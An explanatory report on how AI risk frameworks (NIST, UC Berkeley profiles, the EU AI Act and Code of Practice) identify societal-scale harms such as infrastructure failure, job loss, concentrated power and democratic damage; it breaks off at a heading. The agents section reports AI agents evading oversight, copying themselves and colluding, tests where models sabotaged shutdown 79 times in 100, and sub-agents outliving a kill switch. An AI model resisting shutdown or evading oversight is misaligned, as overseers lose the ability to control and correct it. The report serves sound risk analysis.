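# Identifying and assessing the societal-scale harms of AI: critical infrastructure, concentrated power, job loss and democratic institutions

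## Societal-scale harm and the steps of risk management

A societal-scale harm of artificial intelligence (AI) is damage to the functioning of a whole society, or of one of its main systems, beyond any harm to particular users or firms. Guidance for AI developers singles out four: the disabling of critical infrastructure, the concentration of power, mass job loss, and damage to democratic institutions. The guidance mostly concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. One such model may run inside a bank's fraud checks, a hospital's records system and a city's traffic control. A flaw in the model, or a decision by the firm that owns it, can affect millions of people.

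Developers and regulators approach these harms mainly through risk management, a discipline that engineers, insurers and banks practised long before AI.

### The steps and their vocabulary

A risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event over a stated period with its magnitude, meaning how large the harm would be. Suppose a company plans to release a model that electricity grid operators could use to forecast demand and schedule power stations. Its risk managers first list what could go wrong, such as the model misjudging demand during a heatwave or an attacker feeding it false meter readings. They estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each event, then compare the result with the company's risk tolerance, the level of risk its leaders will accept. If a risk exceeds that level, the company can repair the model, restrict its use, shift the cost to an insurer or abandon the release. The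 risk managers review the list later, because the model, its users and summer weather will have changed. Many organisations keep the list as a risk register, which records each risk with its rating, the evidence, the person responsible and the conditions that would prompt a new review.

The main reference for AI risk management in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that develops technical standards. Organisations follow it voluntarily, but *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) points out that insurers and courts may expect a developer to show reasonable use of it as part of due care.

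NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and working culture that the other functions depend on, including executives' responsibility for decisions about risk. Map covers identifying risks. Under item 1.1, a developer documents the system's purposes and settings, along with its possible effects on people, organisations, society and the planet. Under item 5.1, the developer records how likely and how large each effect is, based on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and the views of outsiders. Measure covers testing and tracking risks, starting with the most significant, and NIST asks developers to document any risks they cannot measure. Manage covers deciding which risks to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept.

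Estimation thus begins in Map, before most of the testing. After mapping, an organisation should know enough to make the first real decision, which is whether to go ahead at all. NIST's *Map*, the chapter on identification in a companion playbook, adds that an organisation may consider a "no-go" if it finds the risk prohibitively difficult to map. No developer can list every use of a general-purpose model, so applying this advice strictly to such models would stop many releases.

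In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation from the framework. Misinformation is one way AI could damage democratic institutions. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" stands for super intelligence), which has the same four functions.

### The four harms

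Critical infrastructure comprises the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, health care, finance, transport and communications. Attackers might use an AI model to break into a grid's control systems and cut electricity to a whole region. An accident could do similar damage if hospitals, banks and grid operators all relied on one model and it malfunctioned everywhere in the same week. This would be a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. The home page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* has an April 2026 concept note for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, addressed more to the operators who adopt AI than to the firms that build the models.

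Concentration of power means that a few people, firms or states control AI, its benefits, or the political and economic power that it gives. For example, two companies' assistants might handle most of a country's shopping, job applications and legal questions, and each company might quietly bias the advice towards its own interests. In its 2022 comments to NIST, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, described this conflict as a question of loyalty between provider and user. Users may presume that a system serves them, while the provider has the motive and the opportunity to steer them. The conflict becomes a societal-scale harm when so few providers serve so many people that the public has no alternative.

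Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or wages because AI does work that people used to do. If one insurer replaces two hundred claims clerks, the clerks suffer, but most of them find other work. If insurers, banks and public offices across a country all replace their clerks within three years, the clerks are all looking for work at the same time, tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises.

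Democratic institutions include elections, legislatures, courts and the press. Polarisation (growing distance or hostility between political camps) and extremism count as harms to these institutions, which work only while the losing side accepts the result and disputes stay within the law. Barrett and colleagues give the example of social media algorithms that choose what people see. An algorithm designed to maximise engagement learns to promote extremist content and disinformation because they keep people on the site. The political effect is unintended and results from choosing the wrong measure to maximise.

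### Where the list came from

While drafting its framework, NIST acknowledged that catastrophic risks were hard to turn into practical instructions. Barrett and colleagues, four researchers at UC Berkeley, set out to write those instructions. They wanted text that NIST could adopt quickly, so they favoured ideas with a precedent in existing standards, and their list of societal impacts partly reuses older phrases.

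"Damage to or incapacitation of a critical infrastructure sector" comes from NIST's 2012 information security handbook, *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30). Its Table H-2 gives examples of harm under five headings: an organisation's operations, its assets, individuals, other organisations, and the nation. Damage to infrastructure is listed under the nation, along with loss of continuity in government and damage to national reputation. "Impacts on democratic institutions and quality of life" comes from NISTIR 8062, a 2017 NIST report on privacy engineering in federal systems. In that report, considering such wider repercussions was optional for agencies assessing the impact of a privacy problem. Barrett and colleagues put both phrases into a list of impacts that every AI developer should look for, and added environmental impacts.

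Of the other two harms, job displacement appears in the paper only as a question under human rights, about how an AI system might affect the rights to decent work and an adequate standard of living. Concentration of power is not on the list. The paper did recommend separate guidance for general-purpose AI, which Berkeley researchers later wrote and which is now the Berkeley profile. The EU Code of Practice covers related topics for model providers in Europe.

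Assessors of infrastructure damage could draw on decades of practice in security engineering, while assessors of concentrated power had no existing wording or scale to start from.

### The scale for magnitude

To rate the size of a harm, Barrett and colleagues adapted another table from the same handbook, the five-level Table H-3. The scores below are from NIST's original, but the Berkeley version omits them.

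| Level | Score out of 100 | Expected effect | What that could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | Several severe or catastrophic effects | More than one outcome from the row below |
| High | 80–95 | One severe or catastrophic effect | An organisation cannot perform a primary function; major financial loss; deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| Moderate | 21–79 | A serious effect | Primary functions continue but work much less well; significant financial loss; significant injuries that do not threaten life |
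| Low | 5–20 | A limited effect | Primary functions continue with a noticeable loss of effectiveness; minor financial loss; minor harm to people |
| Very low | 0–4 | A negligible effect | No example given |

Barrett and colleagues changed "the Nation" to "the Nation or society as a whole" in one place. Their larger addition was a set of warning signs that a system could have severe or catastrophic consequences for society. They list the potential for correlated failures across high-stakes fields, for the same bias to affect a large share of the population, for many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, and for large harms from badly specified goals. They associate the potential for many unintended uses or misuses with general-purpose models and with systems that could help to improve AI itself. These signs are all properties of the system and its deployment, so an assessor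 can look for them before any harm occurs.

UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a letter to the agency from members of the same group, used Table H-3 as a precedent for asking AI developers to consider catastrophes. NIST's cybersecurity guidance already led readers, through two cross-references, to a scale that included the word "catastrophic".

The scale is coarse at the top, where it matters most for societal-scale harms. A failure that kills three patients in one hospital counts as "high", and a month-long national blackout counts as "very high", just one step up. For general-purpose models, Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest adding numerical estimates, such as expected deaths or quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), which can show that one scenario is thousands of times worse than another. These estimates help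 with blackouts, but it is much less clear what unit would measure the harm from a weakened court or an economy controlled by three firms.

### How small or hidden harms grow

Many societal-scale harms would not look catastrophic at first. Barrett and colleagues describe five ways a risk can grow or go unnoticed. They call these "systemic risks", in a broader sense than in EU law. Their definitions come from the Future of Life Institute's comments and from Richard Mallah's remarks at a NIST workshop. The examples below are hypothetical.

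Accumulated risk consists of small harms that add up to a major one over time. An AI search tool answers questions that readers once took to their local newspaper, and the paper loses a few subscribers each month. No single month's loss is alarming, but after ten years the town has no reporter at council meetings.

With accrued risk, the probability of harm builds up over time. If an accident has probability *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 5% chance each year therefore becomes about a 40% chance over ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A company that looks only at the coming year will underestimate the risk to a society that keeps the system for a decade.

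Correlation risk arises when many users or copies of a system make the same decision. For example, a recruitment model might slightly underrate applicants from one region. At a single employer the effect is small, and the model passes its accuracy tests. Once most employers use the model, the same applicants are rejected wherever they apply, whereas human recruiters have differing prejudices and some would have accepted them. The infrastructure models discussed later cover how to calculate the effects of such shared failures.

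A latent risk shows few or no signs during training and release. It emerges when conditions change, people find new uses for a model, or a larger version gains abilities its predecessor lacked. The grid-forecasting model from the earlier example might perform well for years and then fail in a heatwave hotter than anything in its training data.

A compounding risk causes harm only when combined with a second problem or an unusual set of circumstances. For example, if ambulance dispatch software crashes, human dispatchers can take over. But if the service has laid off its dispatchers because the software worked so well, and the crash comes during a storm, people die waiting for an ambulance. In this case, laying off workers removed the safeguard for critical infrastructure.

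The types overlap. The heatwave failure is latent, and it is also correlated if neighbouring grids use the same model. The Future of Life Institute listed a sixth type, adversarial risk, in which someone searches for inputs that make a system fail. Barrett and colleagues left it out of the five because assessors can already rate attacks on the ordinary scale. The institute wanted red teams, which deliberately try to expose a system's weaknesses, to look for each type alone and in combination during the Map function. Neither document contains measurements of how often the types occur. Assessors can use the types to widen their search for risks, but not to estimate the likelihoods that Map 5.1 calls for.

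### Why the process fits these harms poorly

NIST designed its risk-assessment tables for organisations protecting their own work. The examples in Table H-3 concern an organisation's functions, assets and finances, plus injuries to individuals. A developer could avoid all of these harms while local newspapers closed and political camps stopped speaking to each other. NIST kept this focus in October 2026, when its notice *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) presented draft guidance that helps organisations express technology risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms".

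Barrett and colleagues argue that a prudent firm should count large harms to society because they tend to hurt the firm too, through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability. The argument is sound where someone can trace the damage to its source, as investigators might after a blackout, but it is weaker for polarisation, which many companies and ordinary politics all contribute to. Developers may also be tempted to offset harms with benefits. The Future of Life Institute asked NIST to tell them not to subtract benefits from harms, and to document how they weigh the two. The case for this is especially strong for societal-scale harms, because the firm gets much of the benefit while outsiders bear most of the harm.

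The number of contributors causes a separate difficulty. NIST acknowledges that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot see or control the other parts. Barrett and colleagues would divide the work by what each party knows, so the developer of a general-purpose model would handle early risks and high-stakes misuses, and the firm that builds a product on it would assess that product's setting. This assigns tasks within one supply chain but does not give anyone the total harm across competing chains. If twelve developers each account for a twelfth of the job losses in an occupation, each may honestly rate its own contribution as low.

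The ratings also become less reliable over time. Barrett and colleagues want developers to reassess risks at major milestones or at least once a year, and to ask whether their answers would change over a longer period. They suggest listing trigger events in the risk register, such as the failure of a safeguard or the early arrival of much more powerful AI, and bringing in historians and social scientists for the most general systems. But the standard tables tend to lower the ratings of rare events. NIST puts an accident that happens less than once in ten years in the lowest band for occurrence. Even if such an accident would almost certainly cause several catastrophic effects, its risk is rated "moderate", the same as a near-certain event with only serious effects. If the accident is also unlikely to lead to harm when it occurs, the rating falls to "low", which NIST defines as a risk expected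 to have limited adverse effects.

Organisations may adjust these tables, but Barrett and colleagues tell them not to ignore a scenario because it is improbable or because nobody can yet measure it. NIST went further in its 2022 draft, saying that where catastrophic risks are present, developers should stop until they have sufficiently reduced them. UC Berkeley researchers urged the agency to keep that passage. In the same draft, NIST left each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, so a private company would decide how much risk of a blackout or a damaged election the rest of the country should bear.

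## What standards and EU law ask developers to identify

Developers can consult three main sets of documents to decide which societal-scale harms to look for. Researchers at UC Berkeley have written voluntary guidance for general-purpose models and for AI agents. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code that shows companies how to comply with it. In the United States, NIST has several voluntary publications and is replacing the central one. The documents overlap most on deliberate attacks and large-scale manipulation. They differ on accidents, job loss and concentrated power, and on how much work a developer must do after identifying a harm.

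### The Berkeley profile

A profile adapts NIST's framework to one technology or industry. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) covers general-purpose models and is mainly for the companies that build the largest ones. Now in version 1.1, it keeps NIST's item numbers and lists nine high-priority steps as the minimum for developers. Two of them, Map 1.1 and Map 5.1, concern identifying harms and judging their size.

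Under Map 1.1, a developer lists the ways people could foreseeably use, misuse or abuse a model, including ways that nobody intended. It then lists the possible effects on its own organisation, other organisations, individuals, groups and society. Effects on society include polarisation, extremism and environmental damage. Suppose a company sells a Spanish tutor that can hold long telephone conversations. Call centres could use the same model to replace staff, and a political group could use it to ring two million voters and tell each a different false story. The company should therefore list lost call-centre jobs and damage to an election, even though it built the product for teaching.

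As in the group's 2022 paper, some of these harms first come up as questions about human rights, such as how a system could affect people's participation in government. These questions help developers notice effects on people who never use the model.

Under Map 5.1, Barrett and colleagues tell developers to prioritize risks by magnitude as well as likelihood, especially when an effect would be irreversible or catastrophic. A developer that ranked risks by likelihood alone would address rude answers, which happen daily, before a regional blackout. The developer also rates effects on the five-level scale or a similar one and checks a list of factors that could make them severe.

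Several factors correspond to the four harms. For democratic institutions, the developer considers whether the model could damage trust or democratic processes, for instance by filling the media with false images and text. For infrastructure, it looks for correlated failures across several high-stakes fields and for misuse to build cyberweapons. For labour displacement, it considers whether AI could automate jobs without creating enough good ones to replace them. The group expects this to increase inequality and the "polarization of employment" unless governments intervene strongly. The phrase usually means that middle-paid jobs disappear while high-paid and low-paid ones remain. Inequality overlaps with concentration of power, but an unequal economy can still have many competing AI suppliers.

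Another factor covers harms with many contributors. The group warns of "diffusion of responsibility", in which systems from many developers together cause damage that none of them intended. Its example is the "Production Web", a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In it, companies automate their management one after another and trade more and more with each other, until their combined activity uses up resources that people need to live.

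These factors are more useful for finding risks than for ranking them. Every leading model today writes software, persuades people and does office work, so nearly all would show most of the factors. Barrett and colleagues expect greater harm where more factors are present and where they interact, but they left a scoring system for a possible later version.

They refer developers to databases of AI incidents for estimating likelihood. These databases can easily record a chatbot's dangerous answer, but they can hardly record a job that an employer never advertises. NIST's playbook, which the group quotes here, also suggests simulations and econometric methods (statistical analysis of economic data), which are better for estimating the likelihood of blackouts and job losses.

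Developers should also record the likelihood and magnitude of benefits. For the telephone model, these might include shorter waits and a cheap interpreter for patients who do not speak their doctor's language. NIST suggests that a team independent of the model's designers assess both benefits and harms. That team will find that the model helps callers but harms call-centre workers, and the company must still decide how to weigh the two groups' interests.

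### Guidance for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web browsers and sometimes handing parts of the work to other agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that six Berkeley researchers published a separate profile for agents in February 2026 because guidance built around models could not adequately address systems that make independent decisions. The added risks include agents that evade human oversight, copy themselves, collude, or pass misinformation to one another. Spreading misinformation this way can produce something like a correlated failure, since a false report from one news-gathering agent could reach thousands of trading, drafting and advice agents before a person reads the original.

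*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a Stanford Law School commentary on the profile, criticizes its controls rather than its list of risks. The commentary describes the profile as the most comprehensive public framework for agents, but argues that its controls still assume agents take separate steps that a person can review. For example, the Berkeley researchers recommend a human check after an agent has worked unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls to other software. By then the agent may already have made the decisions that matter. The commentary proposes requiring approval before any sensitive action.

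The author raises a similar objection to emergency shutdown. An agent may have delegated tasks to other agents and shared access keys with them, and those agents keep running when an operator stops the first one. The Berkeley researchers themselves cite tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. The author also doubts that permissions fixed in advance can contain agents whose tasks expand as they work.

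The objection to checkpoints is only partly fair, because the Berkeley researchers also recommend a check when an agent requests something outside its set scope, and that check can happen before the agent acts. The author also promotes a personal catalogue of 48 controls without test results showing that they work better. The point about shutdown is stronger, particularly for infrastructure. If a utility stops an agent that schedules power stations, the agent's sub-agents might keep sending instructions to individual plants. Neither set of controls would do much about job loss or concentrated power, which can result from agents doing exactly what their owners want.

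### Systemic risk in the AI Act

EU law starts from a definition. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
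3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, the series of firms that build on a model and sell the results.

The Act's preamble gives examples, including disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes and economic security. The four harms in this report can all fit the second condition, but the first is harder to meet. If insurers across Europe replaced their claims clerks with a cheap model two years behind the best, the job losses might be enormous, but they would arguably not be specific to the most advanced capabilities, because an ordinary model caused them. If only the newest models could do the clerks' work, the same losses could qualify. A harm may therefore stop meeting the definition as the technology behind it becomes common, which is also when most employers would adopt that technology.

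The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter regard this condition as the core of the definition. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers (the Act's term for companies that put models on the market). The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. Among other remedies, they suggested that the Commission enforce the rules only for risks specific to frontier capabilities. That would keep the number of regulated companies small but leave out harm from very widely used older models.

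### How providers search for systemic risks

The Commission published the EU Code of Practice, which includes a safety chapter, in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties also apply to providers that do not sign. Under the safety chapter, a signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again. At a minimum, it must complete this process before it puts the model on the market. It also runs lighter tests during the model's life, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

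Measure 2.1 of the Code contains the procedure for identification. Every signatory must assess four specified risks, listed in Appendix 1.4:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions

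A signatory must also search for other systemic risks. It first lists candidates from the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the kinds of harm in the Act's definition. The appendix's examples include risks to critical sectors, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power. The signatory draws on general research, information about similar models, reports of serious incidents and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office, which supervises these providers.

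The company then examines the nature and sources of each candidate. The tests in Appendix 1.2 come in two groups. The essential ones repeat the three conditions of the Act. The others are signs that strengthen the case, and a risk need not show them all:

- It grows with a model's capabilities.
- It grows with the number of users.
- It develops faster than people can respond.
- It sets off other risks.
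- It is hard to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

A cyberattack on a power grid shows nearly all these signs. Job loss shows fewer, since it usually takes years and involves thousands of employers. Power also tends to concentrate slowly, but the concentration grows with the number of users and may be very hard to reverse.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper, describes a Chinese scheme that sorts the risks of AI applications into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. These categories are much broader than the EU's specified risks and can cover most societal-scale harms.

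### Harms outside the specified risks

The specified risks cover only some of the ways AI could harm critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. If criminals use a model to break into a grid's control systems, the resulting blackout falls under cyber offence. If several utilities rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, there is no attack, so the provider has to consider the blackout only as a possible risk to critical sectors. A covert campaign to turn voters against each other counts as harmful manipulation. Polarisation may also grow because millions of people use assistants that agree with whatever they already think, but that process involves no strategy, so it probably falls outside harmful manipulation. The specified risks don't cover labour displacement or concentration of power at all, although job loss could come under economic security.

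For a harm that appears only among the examples in Appendix 1.1, the provider must do the search and the analysis. If it concludes that the harm does not meet the tests for a systemic risk, the Code does not require it to go on to evaluate the model for that harm or reduce the harm. Otherwise, almost the whole procedure applies. The provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and gathers evidence, using sources the Code suggests such as literature reviews, market analyses, incident data, forecasts and expert interviews. It then evaluates the model, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

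For the specified risks, a provider must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, such as how sophisticated a cyberattack it can carry out. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility makes sense for concentration of power, which depends on contracts, prices and market share as well as the model's abilities, but it also makes companies' judgements harder to compare.

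The provider makes the decisive judgement itself and reports its process to the AI Office. It has an incentive to conclude that job loss or its own market power is not a systemic risk. Two principles in the chapter's introduction limit its freedom somewhat. In cases of doubt, signatories agree to interpret the list of risks in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. They also accept the precautionary principle, which favours action before the science is complete, and agree to consider trends in how quickly people are adopting models. Adoption trends matter particularly for job loss and concentrated power, because these harms depend on how many firms and people use a model, and a provider that looked only at its current customers would miss most of them.

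The drafters changed their minds about which risks companies should have to consider. The second draft, of December 2024, required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, of March 2025, moved it to a separate list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The final version again requires companies to look for a broad range of harms, but discrimination is still not one of the four specified risks, which are the only ones certain to receive a full assessment.

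### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm and starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
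| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Disruptions to infrastructure have the shortest reporting deadline, but only if they are "irreversible", a word that is open to interpretation. Engineers can usually restore power after a blackout, even one that has closed hospitals for a week. A provider might therefore claim that such an outage was reversible and report it under the longer deadline for deaths or damage to health.

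A provider cannot meet a two-day deadline unless it already keeps suitable records. According to the European Commission's chapter, the relevant information is often scattered among different parties and may have been overwritten before the provider hears of the incident. Signatories therefore agree to set up ways to track this information before an incident occurs. They also agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

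The deadlines suit events that happen on a specific date. An election result or a wave of redundancies may also have a date, but investigators could need years to establish whether a particular model contributed. When polarisation is gradual, there is no moment when a provider becomes aware of an incident.

### NIST's documents and the American position

NIST published a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code) in July 2024. It covers twelve risks, of which the closest to damage to democratic institutions is information integrity, which includes the spread of false content. The twelve do not include labour displacement or concentration of power, though NIST mentions labour markets and "algorithmic monocultures" (many organisations relying on the same model) as examples of effects that go beyond any single system. NIST limited the profile to risks for which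 evidence already existed, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This kept the profile practical in 2024, but a developer who relies on it now may overlook harms that have become more plausible since.

Most of the suggested actions concern particular products. For Map 5.1, NIST advises developers to look for harms from misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and to consider telling people when they are dealing with AI. Under another item, it advises organisations to look for excessive reliance on outside data and to arrange fallbacks. A hospital that followed this advice would be better prepared for a supplier's failure, but if every hospital in the region chose the same fallback, they could still fail together.

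The White House's July 2025 instruction to remove misinformation from NIST's main framework also covered climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers could still assess these topics because the framework is voluntary, but American companies that use it to show due care would have less reason to examine false political content, which is the main route to democratic harm in the guidance from both Berkeley and NIST.

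NIST has been adding guidance on infrastructure. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note dated 7 April, NIST staff members Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out plans for a profile that would help operators choose and manage AI systems and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. Their examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks, software that monitors a plant, and systems that predict whether a power network will remain stable. They stress predictable behaviour, resistance to attack and "graceful degradation", meaning that a damaged system loses some functions gradually rather than collapsing all at once.

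These properties would make a single plant safer, but the note covers less about failures that several operators share. Sheh and Stanley want more visibility along the AI supply chain, which could reveal that ten utilities depend on one model, but they do not list such dependence as a risk. An operator can test its own equipment without knowing what its neighbours have bought, so somebody with a view of the whole sector, such as a regulator or the model's developer, would have to check for shared dependence.

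On 9 December 2026, NIST announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to its main framework. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a presidential order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". AI companies typically use that word for hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities, but the old framework covers AI in general. The Berkeley profile for general-purpose models is based on version 1.0, so developers who use the profile will need to check its item numbers and advice against version 2.0 once NIST finalizes the text.

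### The four harms in the main documents

The table lists the most relevant entries for each harm. One EU column lists examples that a provider must consider, and the other lists the specified risks that it must always assess in full.

| Harm | Berkeley profile, version 1.1 | EU Code: examples to consider | EU Code: specified risks | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled critical infrastructure | Correlated failures; misuse for cyberweapons | Critical sectors | Cyberattacks, but not accidents | Planned profile for infrastructure operators |
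| Concentration of power | Inequality, which overlaps with it | Concentration of power | None | Not among the twelve generative AI risks |
| Labour displacement | Labour market disruption; effects on living standards | Economic security | None | Mentioned as a wider effect, but not among the twelve risks |
| Damage to democratic institutions | Damage to democratic processes; polarisation and extremism | Democratic processes | Harmful manipulation, but not unintended polarisation | Information integrity, one of the twelve risks |

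## Theories of how AI displaces workers and concentrates power

To write scenarios for labour displacement or concentration of power, a provider needs a theory of how AI changes what employers and governments want from people. Economists have a standard model of how automation affects the demand for workers. AI researchers have added two arguments about power: that people could slowly lose influence as institutions stop needing them, and that a small group could use AI to take over a state.

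### The task model of automation

In the task model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs. A claims clerk at an insurer reads forms, checks them against the policy, telephones customers and decides what to pay. Software might take over the reading and checking and leave the rest. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain the demand for labour through the balance of three effects. The displacement effect is the work people lose when machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect is the work they gain because automation makes goods cheaper, so customers buy more and the remaining human tasks multiply. The reinstatement effect is the work they gain from new tasks that people do better, relative to machines. In simplified form:

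change in labour demand = − displacement + productivity effect + new tasks

Suppose a country's insurers pay for a million hours of claims work a month, and AI starts doing 30% of it. Cheaper handling lets the insurers cut premiums and sell more policies, which leads to more claims. Each claim now needs 70% as much labour as before, so a 10% rise in claims adds 70,000 hours of work a month and a 40% rise adds 280,000.

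| Hours of human work a month | Customers respond weakly | Customers respond strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI takes over | −300,000 | −300,000 |
| Additional claims | +70,000 | +280,000 |
| New tasks, such as auditing the AI and hearing appeals | +30,000 | +100,000 |
| Net change | −200,000 | +80,000 |

Both columns assume the same AI. In a real economy, much of the extra demand would appear elsewhere. Families that save on insurance might eat out more often, which helps cooks but does little for a 55-year-old clerk. The model also implies that mediocre AI can be worse for workers than excellent AI. A system only slightly cheaper than the staff it replaces displaces just as many people but barely lowers prices, so it creates little new demand to offset the lost jobs.

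Even in the favourable column, people do a smaller part of the work. Hours rise by 8% while claims rise by 40%, so the human labour in each claim falls by about 23%. More generally, *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that automation always reduces labour's share of output, whether or not it reduces employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that new tasks always raise that share. Workers' bargaining position may depend more on their share of the work than on the number of jobs, which matters for the arguments about power below.

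The balance can worsen without any dramatic invention. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to industry data from before chatbots and attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. Evidence on AI's own effects comes later, with the employment data.

The most serious objection to using this model for AI is that AI may also do the new tasks. Weaving machines and calculators took over narrow jobs, and people could move into more complex ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, draw on work by economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz to argue that AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work. If so, AI could also audit the claims decisions and hear the appeals, and the third row of the table would shrink towards zero.

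Defenders of the model can reply that people need only a comparative advantage over machines, not to be better outright. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people. This reasoning is sound, but it implies only that some work will remain, not that it will pay enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies could also bid up the price of land and energy, which people need to survive. They include a simple model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. An assessor therefore can't conclude from rising wages that the danger has passed.

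### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues are less concerned with wages than with why institutions serve people at all. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need their work and their thinking.
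3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, humanity ends up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed itself.

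A modern government illustrates the second and third steps. It depends largely on taxes from its citizens, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also relies on police officers and soldiers who have families in the same towns as protesters and may refuse an order to shoot them. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and machines did most of the policing, both reasons to treat citizens well would weaken, even if their legal rights stayed the same.

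AI can displace workers and concentrate power without anyone planning it, through decisions that are each reasonable on their own. For example, a ministry automates its tax office to save money, a country automates its army and its rivals follow, and an investment firm that insists on human approval for each trade loses clients to one that doesn't. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

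AI could reduce people's influence over the economy for a long time while appearing to be a success. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, both shares fall while the economy grows fast and most people live comfortably on dividends or state payments. People have more money than before but less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities or affect the laws that govern them.

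The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or similar income instead of by taxing its people. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore everyone else. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, extends the parallel to states that would be funded by taxes from AI, but it overstates the case by listing Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both are high-income countries whose governments share much of the oil money but very little of the power, so they better illustrate relative disempowerment than destitution.

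The argument depends most on its third step. Few people would deny that institutions now depend on workers and taxpayers, and the later steps mostly describe how a problem spreads. But if votes and courts can keep a government attentive to people whose work it no longer needs, mass automation causes an income problem, which taxes and benefits can solve. There is some reason to think votes and courts can do this. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies protect their incomes carefully because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, helped by institutions older than its oil industry.

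Neither example is conclusive, since pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway's government still needs a working population. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the effect of needing people is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. This is a fair reply to anyone confident that elections would be enough, but it also means there is no direct evidence for the third step.

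### Can people and institutions resist?

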